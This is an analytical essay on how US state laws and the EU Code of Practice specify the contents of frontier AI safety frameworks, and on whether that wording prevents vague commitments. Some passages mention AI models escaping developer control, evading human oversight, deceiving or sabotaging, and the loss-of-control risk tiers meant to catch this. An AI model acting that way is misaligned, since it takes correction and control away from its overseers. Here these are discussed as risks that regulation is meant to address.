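# Legal content requirements for frontier AI safety frameworks and whether they prevent vagueness

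## Why laws began to list what a safety framework must contain

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit the severe risks of its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers began writing these documents voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring them, and the European Union has done something similar through a code of practice tied to its AI Act. The state laws and the code all list what a framework must cover.

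### Models, thresholds and mitigations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Because that limit keeps moving, US state legislators chose a threshold they could measure, more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, counts later fine-tuning towards the total. It requires only developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish a framework (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Computing power is a rough guide to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that better algorithms may produce high-risk systems with less computing power than people once expected.

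SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert-level help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escape its developer's control.

Most frameworks handle such risks with if-then rules. If a model reaches a threshold, meaning a set level of capability or risk, the rule calls for further assessment or for mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk. Some mitigations concern safety, such as filters that block dangerous outputs. Others concern security, mainly protecting the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic,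 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards as a precaution when they could not rule out that a new model might help someone build a biological weapon.

### From the Seoul commitments to statutes

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

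The Seoul text already listed required content, and the list was fairly demanding on paper. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies committed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They also committed to set out explicit processes for responding when a model reached a threshold. A closing note adds that an assessor should be able to tell whether a model has breached a threshold.

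Nobody could enforce these commitments. By November 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced a framework. Six of the sixteen original signers do not appear on their list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

California's legislature had meanwhile passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, and outside audits, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and emphasized transparency. He signed a later bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. SB 53's findings state that the major developers have made frameworks an industry best practice, but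 that not all developers' reporting is "consistent and sufficient", and call for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective".

The bill ended up standardizing disclosures only loosely. In July 2025, an Assembly committee strengthened it with amendments that, by the committee's own account, required developers to include capability thresholds. Later amendments mostly weakened it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from that September, notes that they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Without audits or prescribed standards, the bill relied mostly on its list of required topics to keep frameworks informative.

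The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to maintain a framework and send each update to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models (Zhu, *Silent Revision*, 2026). New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, the legislature amended it in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with its own law. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the think tank AEI, treats the three states' laws as a group built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

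CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine such texts, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators largely took their lists of required topics from documents that the leading developers had already written, so the lists are more likely to bring lagging developers up to existing practice than to push the leaders beyond it.

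### Why a duty to keep one's word rewards saying little

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Because the developer writes the framework itself, the duty to comply discourages exact promises. A developer that promises to run a named test before every release violates the law the first time it skips the test, while a promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise writing less, or writing it more loosely. A content requirement is meant to counter this by setting a minimum. If the framework must describe thresholds and security practices, the developer can no longer protect itself by leaving them out. It may still be able to protect itself by describing them loosely, and how far it can do so depends on the wording of each law and on who reads the framework.

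It is hard to say how strong the incentive is in practice. A fine of at most $1 million per violation is small for a company with revenues above $500 million. A developer can also change a promise it regrets if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The incentive would push changes in this direction, but so could competition or second thoughts about the science, and Zhu did not measure what caused the changes.

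A dispute in February 2026 shows the mechanism more directly. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed this one lacked. OpenAI said it had complied with the law and called its framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, had read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

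Whoever was right, the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had written a fairly specific clause, and OpenAI's defence relied on the part of that clause that was not specific enough. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, remarked on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", summarising the law as requiring only that a developer adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

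### Four levels of detail

Calling a framework "vague" is imprecise, so it helps to distinguish four levels of detail at which a framework can treat any given matter. It can omit the matter, or mention it, which shows little more than that the developer has thought about it. It can describe a procedure, including who does what, in what order, and what happens as a result. Or it can make a testable commitment, a promise exact enough that an outsider with the relevant records could tell whether the developer had kept it. No statute uses this scale, but it provides a way to compare laws that word their requirements differently.

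An imaginary developer has to address the risk that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) observes that published frameworks mostly use slight variations on one threshold for this risk, which is whether the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The example clause below starts from that threshold. The clause and all its figures are invented.

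If the developer omits the matter, its framework covers cyberattacks and loss of control and has nothing on biology. If it mentions the matter, the clause might read:

> We evaluate our models for risks of biological misuse and apply appropriate safeguards.

With a procedure described, it grows to this:

> Before releasing a frontier model, our biosecurity team tests whether it could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to produce a biological weapon, compared with other available resources. The team uses question sets and trials with human participants, and reports to our safety committee. If the committee concludes that the model gives such help, we strengthen its output filters before release.

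A testable commitment is longer again, and much less comfortable to sign:

> Before releasing a frontier model, we will run a trial with at least 60 adults who have no university training in biology. Half will use the model with its safeguards switched off and half will use only a search engine. Outside experts will score each participant's written plan for producing a biological agent against a fixed marking scheme. If the model group's average score is at least 20 percentage points above the search group's, we will not release the model until its output filters block at least 95% of 1,000 test requests written by an outside laboratory. We will publish both results on the day of release.

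The practical difference lies in what the developer can do without breaking its word.

| What the developer does | Matter omitted | Matter mentioned | Procedure described | Testable commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases a model with no biological testing at all | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Has one employee put a few questions to the model, then releases it | No breach | Probably no breach | Breach | Breach |
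| Runs the full trial and finds a gap of 26 points; the committee decides that the help is not "significant"; releases the model with its ordinary filters | No breach | Probably no breach | Probably no breach | Breach |

The last row is the most worrying because it describes a developer that did the work, got a troubling result and released the model anyway. The word "significantly" leaves the decision with the committee, even though the procedural clause looks thorough. An outsider could show a breach only by proving that the committee never met or never reached the conclusion it recorded. Many real thresholds depend on a similar word.

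A testable commitment needs both an exact condition and a binding verb, so a number alone does not put a clause at the top level. "We may delay release if the gap exceeds 20 points" includes a figure but does not commit the developer to anything. Zhu grades how binding commitments are on a separate scale, from "must" down to "may", and places plain present-tense statements such as "we test" at the top of that scale.

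The most exact clause is not always the best one. Bengio and colleagues report that the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk and for tying capabilities to them, so a developer that sets a threshold of "20 percentage points" is partly guessing. The trial may also be obsolete a year later, leaving the developer committed to a test that no longer measures the danger. Some details of a test or a security system are also unsafe to publish, which is one reason SB 53 allows redactions. These are decent reasons for a framework to describe only a procedure on some matters, but they do not justify the one-line version.

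### Too vague to assess, or clear and inadequate

Critics of safety frameworks often conflate two complaints. One is that a framework is too vague for anyone to tell what the developer will do. The other is that the developer's plans are clear but inadequate.

Suppose the imaginary developer keeps its testable clause but changes two figures. The gap that triggers action is now 60 points, and the filters need to block only half of the test requests. In the trial, people with the search engine average 20% and people with the model average 75%. The gap is 55 points, so the developer releases the model with no extra protection and still keeps its promise. The clause is exact and checkable, but most people would consider it reckless given their views on biological weapons.

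The one-line clause has the opposite fault, because "appropriate safeguards" could mean excellent filters or almost no protection, and a critic who calls the safeguards inadequate is guessing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve published frameworks, found that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions, to judge whether its planned responses are adequate, and to determine whether it has kept its commitments. The Seoul text had already listed adequacy and adherence as separate things for outsiders to help assess.

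Vagueness and inadequacy need different remedies. A reviewer can catch vagueness by checking the framework against a list and asking whether a reader could tell what will happen in a given case. Catching inadequacy requires someone with the authority to decide, for example, how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and to enforce that decision. SB 53 supplies no such standard. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer can comply by candidly describing weak measures.

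A developer criticized for an inadequate clause can also easily avoid further criticism by making the clause vague. If it replaces "60 percentage points" with "a significant increase", its critics no longer have a specific figure to object to, and the developer need not change its conduct.

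## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require a framework to say

How much detail the law requires determines whether a developer can lawfully replace an exact figure with "a significant increase". In California, that depends largely on one phrase in SB 53, which requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten listed topics (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). New York has adopted the same ten topics with a stricter opening phrase, and Illinois has adopted them with California's wording.

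These laws cover few companies. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, a San Francisco Public Press news article on SB 53's passage, reported that five met the bill's conditions on computing power and revenue: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

### California's ten topics

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". "Protocols" suggests steps that people follow, while "approaches" is looser, because a company's approach can be a worked-out procedure or just a general attitude. For each topic, it is useful to work out whether the least a developer could write to comply is a fact about itself, a procedure, or only an attitude.

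1. Incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices. An attitude is enough here. The developer can write that it takes relevant standards into account without naming any of them.
2. Defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. This calls for a procedure. The developer has to describe how it sets thresholds and checks models against them, but the wording stops short of requiring the thresholds themselves. Several tiers are optional, so one general threshold for all catastrophic risks would do.
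3. Applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments. This is also a procedure, since the developer must connect its test results to its protective measures. It need not state which measure follows from which result.
4. Reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Again a procedure. The law leaves open who decides, what counts as adequate, and how much internal use is extensive.
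5. Using third parties to assess risks and test whether mitigations work. An attitude is probably enough, and it may be a negative one.
6. Revisiting and updating the framework. This calls for a procedure, and it is the most exact item on the list. It covers any criteria that trigger an update, and also how the developer decides that it has changed a model enough to need a new transparency report, the public document that accompanies a release. That is a yes-or-no decision, so an answer without some kind of rule would look incomplete.
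7. Cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights. This comes closest to requiring a fact, because the developer has to point to something it actually does. A single practice might be enough, such as limiting which employees can reach the weights, and the developer may redact details.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. A procedure, but for a narrow class of events. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers injury as a result, so a framework need not describe the response to a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.
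9. Instituting internal governance practices to make sure that employees carry out the rest. This is a procedure, though possibly a very thin one, such as a yearly report to the board. The developer does not have to name a responsible official.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models. A procedure, which must cover the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

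By this count, seven topics require a procedure, two require an attitude, one requires a fact, and none requires a number.

The list also follows the stages of risk management and names few specific dangers. Biological weapons and cyberattacks appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but not among the ten topics. The content requirement therefore makes it harder for a developer to leave out a stage than a danger. A framework with no entry on weight security would plainly violate the law, but a developer whose framework never mentions biology could argue that its general threshold already covers every catastrophic risk.

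Lawyers could read "approaches" in two ways. On the loose reading, a developer complies by stating any approach at all. On the strict reading, the developer must also meet the definition of a frontier AI framework, which requires "protocols". A document that only states ten attitudes does not meet that definition, so a developer that publishes one has not published a framework. The strict reading fits SB 53's findings, which call for standardized and objective reporting. Support for the loose reading comes mostly from the bill's history.

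### How the requirement for detail weakened

The strictest rule in any of these texts is in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of today's framework. Under the enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the protocol had to state its requirements "in an objective manner and with sufficient detail and specificity" for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them.

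This is close to a definition of a testable commitment. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" would have failed, because an outsider could not readily tell whether a given safeguard was appropriate. The protocol also had to cover six further items "in detail", including the conditions for shutting a model down completely and the procedure for changing the protocol. SB 1047 also required the protocol's protections to be good enough, if carried out, to meet the developer's legal duty of reasonable care, so a precise promise to do very little would not have complied.

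The veto is weak evidence against this clause. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that July, quotes a passage from Newsom's veto message. In that passage, Newsom accepts that developers must adopt safety protocols but objects that the vetoed bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading.

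SB 53 was much stricter for part of 2025. After the committee amended it in July, the bill differed from the final law on almost every topic.

| Matter | SB 53 with the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening phrase | "describes in specific detail" | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" |
| Thresholds | The thresholds themselves, how the developer will tell that a model has reached one, and what it will do at each | Defining and assessing thresholds |
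| Third parties | "The extent to which, and how" the developer will use them | Using third parties |
| Reproducibility | How far outsiders can reproduce the developer's assessments | No such topic |
| Incidents | The response steps, whom the developer will notify and when, and whether it can promptly shut down its models | Identifying and responding to incidents |
| Internal use | The testing procedures, and a reporting schedule "specified in days" | Assessing and managing the risk |
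| Standards, release decisions, internal governance | No such topics | Three topics |

Both versions have ten items, but the enacted one covers more subjects in less depth. The largest loss is on thresholds. The committee had said in July that developers should report the thresholds they use so that outside experts could test a model against them and check the developer's claims. Experts cannot do that with a description of how a developer approaches defining thresholds. The July text would also have required an auditor, from 2030, to list any part of the protocol too unclear for anyone to judge compliance.

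One change instead strengthened the requirements. The July text required a developer to write, implement and publish its protocol, while the final text requires it to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. "Implement" may already have meant much the same thing, but the new words leave no doubt that there is an adherence duty, a legal duty to do what one's own framework states. Over one summer, the legislature made it more clearly illegal to break a promise and also made it easier to promise little, which is the combination most likely to produce vague frameworks.

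Nobody has explained why "in specific detail" disappeared. San Francisco Public Press reported that the late changes came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, could not recall many of the details, and a spokesperson said the office could not answer questions about who had made individual edits and why. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is only slightly more helpful, listing "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. A court that consulted this history would probably infer that legislators knew how to require specific detail and decided against it.

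The September analysis also states that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. This supports the loose reading, but it is poor evidence of what the final wording means. The July analysis contains nearly the same sentence about an earlier text that still required specific detail, and committee staff seem to have carried it over.

New York's legislators weakened their bill in a similar way. An early version of the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate labels print A, repeated SB 1047's "readily ascertain" clause almost word for word, omitting only the part about an objective manner. Print B, which passed in June 2025, dropped the clause. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the protocol instead had to enable the developer or a third party to comply with the act, which does not help an outsider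 check the developer's promises. Print B also required developers only to "describe" their protections against critical harm, whereas print A had required them to "specify" these.

Print B still required developers to describe their testing procedure in detail, including how they tested whether someone could misuse or modify the model and whether it could evade control. The protections they described had to be reasonable, and developers had to name senior staff responsible for compliance. They also had to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, but did not have to publish them. The March 2026 amendments replaced this whole definition with California's list.

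### New York's "in detail"

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, copies California's ten topics and its definition of a framework almost exactly. It changes a few words, requiring a framework to describe "in detail how the large frontier developer handles" those topics.

Lawyers have paid little attention to the difference. An alert from the law firm Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes New York's framework requirements as "copied from" California's and omits the words "in detail" from its summary of them. The alert is not a reliable guide to the drafting, however, because it also says the original act required annual audits. That requirement is in print A but not in print B, the version that passed and that the amendments repealed.

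The new words arguably matter. New York's legislators copied nearly everything else, so a change to the one phrase that governs all ten topics looks deliberate. In print B, "in detail" applied only to the testing procedure, and the amended act extends it to everything on the list. "Handles" also points more clearly to conduct, because a company can have an approach to a problem without having done anything about it, but we wouldn't normally say it handles a problem it has ignored. Since the act penalizes failure to publish a "compliant document", a framework without detail could count as a violation even if the developer published it on time.

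New York's act sets no standard for how much detail is enough, whereas SB 1047 would have required enough for a third party to check compliance. Under New York's wording, a developer could write twenty pages on the membership, agenda and reporting lines of its safety committee and still leave the committee free to decide what counts as dangerous. Such a framework would bind the developer to almost nothing. New York therefore probably requires a developer to describe a procedure where California might accept a mention, but it does not require a testable commitment.

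Cooley expects that companies can take a harmonized approach to the California and New York laws. A company that publishes a single framework for every state has to satisfy the strictest wording, so from January 1, 2027, New York's phrase could in practice set the minimum for California too. A company could publish a less detailed version for California, but anyone could then compare the two documents.

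### Illinois and other states

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026. New York's amended wording had already been enacted when Illinois lawmakers passed the bill, but they chose California's weaker wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" the same ten topics, and it defines a framework the same way California does.

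Another law firm alert, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), says the act "closely mirrors" the California and New York laws. That is accurate for the topics the laws cover, but the two earlier laws differ on detail, so Illinois could mirror only one of them there.

Illinois's duty to publish a framework begins on January 1, 2028, two years after California's. By then the largest developers will already have been publishing frameworks on the same ten topics, so Illinois's list alone is unlikely to change what they write. Illinois's main addition is an annual outside audit. The auditor must report on compliance with the whole section containing the list, so could in principle object that a framework does not describe what the list requires.

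No fourth state appears to have enacted a comparable list. Levi and colleagues count Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind, and AEI's October 2026 report covers the same three. CSIS mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) says Connecticut completed legislation at about the same time as Illinois, but neither Levi and colleagues nor AEI includes Connecticut among the states with frontier safety laws.

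### The thinnest text that would comply

A good way to find the minimum is to try to write it. Suppose that the imaginary developer wants to disclose as little as possible about thresholds, California's second topic, and third parties, its fifth. Its lawyers produce this:

> We define thresholds by considering whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and we assess our models against them using methods we consider suitable. We do not use third parties.

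The threshold entry mostly repeats the statute and does not specify a capability, a threshold or a test. Ten entries of this length would fit on one page. It still passes on the loose reading because it does describe, if only barely, how the developer approaches defining and assessing thresholds.

SB 53 does, however, prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that had no thresholds therefore could not safely publish a framework saying it had them.

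Such a developer would take a much greater risk by writing "We use none" under thresholds too. The third topic, mitigations, builds on the results of the threshold assessments, and the fourth, release decisions, also involves reviewing assessments, so a developer without thresholds would have little to put under either. The document would then hardly contain "protocols" to assess and mitigate anything, even on a generous reading of the word.

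A developer can probably meet the third-party requirement by writing "We use none." No other provision on frameworks requires a developer to hire outside evaluators, and legislators had deliberately removed an audit requirement from the bill, so they are unlikely to have restored part of it through a list of things to describe. Someone could object that the topic is "using third parties", and that a developer cannot describe its approach to something it does not do. The July wording would have resolved this objection, because the "extent" to which a developer uses third parties can be zero.

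A cautious lawyer might prefer a different sentence:

> We may use third parties where appropriate.

The developer can hardly break this promise, because it leaves every choice open. It is also much worse for the reader than "We use none", which clearly describes an inadequate practice that critics, customers and legislators can respond to. From the cautious version, readers can't tell whether any outsider has ever tested the company's models. Both statements seem to satisfy California's wording, so the developer has no legal reason to choose the candid one and a fairly good public relations reason to avoid it.

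New York's wording would change some of these results. The threshold entry would probably fail there, since it has no detail of any kind. The lawyers would need something more like this:

> We use one threshold each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model reaches a threshold if our safety committee finds that it would significantly increase the risk of a catastrophe. Before each release, our evaluation team tests the model with question sets and simulated tasks in all three areas. It sends the results to the committee, which records its decision and reasons.

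This is an improvement because a reader learns which dangers the developer tests for, how it tests, and who decides. But the word "significantly" leaves the outcome to the committee, as in the procedural version of the biological weapons clause.

A developer that writes "We use none" about third-party evaluators would probably satisfy New York's law, since it has little more detail to give. "We may use third parties where appropriate" is less likely to satisfy it. If the developer does sometimes hire evaluators, a detailed description of how it handles the matter should include when it hires them and what they examine. New York's wording therefore does more to prevent vagueness than to prevent a bad practice that a developer is willing to admit.

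The one-line version of the biological weapons clause, which promises "appropriate safeguards", would probably be acceptable in California as part of a framework that covers all ten topics, but would probably fail in New York. The procedural version should pass in both states. Only SB 1047 would have posed a problem for it, because a third party has no objective way to check the committee's judgment.

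| Draft text | "Approaches" (California and Illinois) | "In detail" (New York) | "Readily ascertain" (SB 1047, vetoed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold entry that repeats the statute | Probably passes | Probably fails | Fails |
| Threshold entry with three risks and a committee | Passes | Probably passes | Doubtful |
| "We use none" | Probably passes | Probably passes | No such topic |
| "We may use third parties where appropriate" | Probably passes | Doubtful | No such topic |
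| One-line biological clause | Probably passes | Probably fails | Fails |
| Procedural biological clause | Passes | Probably passes | Doubtful |
| Testable biological clause | Passes | Passes | Passes |

These are judgments about wording, and an attorney general or a court could disagree with several of them. Those in the first column are the least certain. Someone who takes the strict reading of SB 53 could reject both the threshold entry that repeats the statute and the one-line clause, arguing that neither describes a protocol.

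The reckless version of the testable clause in the bottom row, with its 60-point trigger, would also pass in every column. SB 1047's separate duty of reasonable care might have ruled it out, but none of the three enacted laws includes such a standard for the content of a framework.

### Annual reviews and published reasons

All three laws require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to update it "as appropriate". If the developer decides to change nothing, it does not have to publish anything about the review. The enacted laws leave the purpose of the review to the developer, whereas SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act specified that it was to account for changes in the models' capabilities and in industry best practices.

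If a developer makes a material change to its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is one of the few ways in which SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047, which would have required publication within 30 days but no justification. Outsiders can use these publications to compare versions and hold the developer to its explanation.

The requirement to publish and justify material changes within 30 days is easy to satisfy. The laws do not define "material" and set no minimum for the justification, which could be a single sentence about reflecting current best practice. The 30 days run from the change, so a developer could loosen a threshold, release a model under the new version, and publish that version and its reasons several weeks later. The statutes do not make clear which version binds the developer in the meantime.

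The duty to publish and justify changes also falls mainly on developers whose frameworks are specific. A company that raises its trigger for action from 20 percentage points to 30 has changed its framework and must publicly explain why. But a company that promised "appropriate safeguards" can remove half of them without changing the text, so it has nothing to publish or justify. This gives a lawyer who wants to avoid awkward public explanations another reason to recommend vaguer wording.

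## What the EU Code of Practice requires a framework to say

The EU Code requires signatories to set "measurable" thresholds, justify them, and cover four named dangers. This makes it harder for a developer to use vague wording such as "appropriate safeguards" to avoid explaining changes. The Code is looser about what a developer does once a model reaches a threshold, and requires only a "high-level description".

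### A voluntary way to comply with Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act sets the binding duties for developers of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces it. These developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that the duties apply to any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The Code adds a requirement to write a framework, which none of the four duties mentions, and lists what the framework must contain.

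Developers do not have to sign the Code, but those that don't "need to demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and notes that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Of the five companies that met California's conditions in 2025, only Meta has not signed. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

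*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory could cover every item on the list and still breach Article 55, for example because its cybersecurity was inadequate. A signatory that leaves out an item could probably still comply with the Act, but would mainly lose its easiest way of showing that it does. In California, by contrast, leaving out one of the ten topics violates SB 53 itself.

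Signatories to the Code also commit to implementing the processes and measures in their frameworks. They therefore have an incentive to write little in Europe too, and the Code's list of required content has to counteract it.

### The contents of a framework under Measure 1.1

The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, each divided into measures. Measure 1.1 lists what a framework must contain, beginning with a general requirement and followed by seven more specific items. The general requirement is a "high-level description" of the developer's existing and planned processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, interprets this as covering Commitments 2 to 6, which concern identifying risks, analyzing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and putting safety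 and security mitigations in place. On this reading, the general requirement covers many topics but demands little detail on each, because the description need only be "high-level".

The framework must describe and justify the trigger points at which the developer runs quick evaluations between its full assessments. Developers can define these by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model, among other things. METR's template sets triggers at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), after each phase of post-training, and before new teams get access. Someone with the company's records could check whether it had kept to all of these. The template has only a placeholder for the justification, which may well be harder to write, because the developer would have to explain, for example, why it chose a doubling rather than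 a tripling.

The framework must also describe and justify the developer's criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including its systemic risk tiers. Measure 4.1 gives the detailed rules.

For each tier, the developer must describe at a high level the safety and security mitigations it would need once a model reached that tier. This goes further than SB 53, which does not require developers to state which mitigation follows from which result. The description need not be detailed, and "stronger output filters and tighter access to model weights" would probably be enough.

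Unlike the state laws, the Code requires forecasts. For every risk that has tiers, the developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A developer could give a range so wide that it could hardly be wrong, but it would have to justify that range in writing, and readers could later compare it with what happened.

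The framework must also state "whether and, if so, by what process" outside actors, including governments, influence decisions to develop, release or use a model. This excludes independent evaluations, which the Code covers elsewhere. The word "whether" requires a yes or a no, so a developer may answer that nobody outside the company has any influence, but "We may consult governments where appropriate" is not an answer. California's wording on third parties allows that kind of evasion.

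The last two items are about the company's own organization. The developer must describe how it allocates responsibility for managing systemic risk, on which Measure 8.1 of the Code gives fairly detailed guidance. It must also describe how it will update the framework and how it determines that a new version is "confirmed", meaning that it has received the approvals the company's own rules require. Both mostly call for facts, and a developer has little to gain from being vague about them.

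### What a systemic risk tier must contain

The Code calls a threshold a "systemic risk tier." Measure 4.1 requires a developer to define "appropriate" tiers for each systemic risk it identifies, and these tiers must meet three conditions.

1. The developer must define them in terms of what the model can do. It may add other elements, such as the model's propensities (what it tends to do) or estimates of risk. A tier that consists only of an outcome, such as "a model that could cause a catastrophe", does not qualify.
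2. They must be measurable.
3. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The third condition requires a company whose model has passed its top tier to add a higher tier, so that the framework continues to cover dangers beyond those the company has already dealt with.

"Measurable" is the most important word in the Code for preventing vagueness, but the glossary does not define it. On a strict reading, someone must be able to run a test whose result determines whether the model has reached the tier, while a looser reading also counts a committee's considered judgment as a measurement. Measure 3.4 gives the loose reading some support because it accepts "moderate" or "critical" as an estimate of risk. The strict reading is still more convincing. Measure 3.4 concerns the probability and severity of harm, which are much harder to measure than a model's capabilities,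 and "measurable" would add very little to Measure 4.1 if any judgment satisfied it.

Writing a measurable tier is difficult even for people who are trying to. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a sample cyberattack tier for models that can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organization, at a cost competitive with human experts. No single test would show whether a model had reached this tier, though the draft notes that its samples illustrate structure and not the right level of detail. The August 2025 version of METR's template makes a similar idea testable. A model reaches the tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR acknowledges that its other descriptions do not always show how to measure a tier.

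If tiers do not suit a particular risk, a developer may use other acceptance criteria, except for the four "specified systemic risks" that the Code names in an appendix. Every signatory must have tiers for these:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, meaning that a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons significantly easier to develop;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
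- cyber offence, meaning that a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale;
- harmful manipulation, meaning that a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The Code closes the gap in the state laws that might let a developer leave out biology. But it treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one item, so a single biological tier arguably satisfies its wording, and a signatory might still try to leave out the others. Harmful manipulation is likely to be the hardest of the Code's risks to measure, because no developer can ethically try to mislead an electorate as a test.

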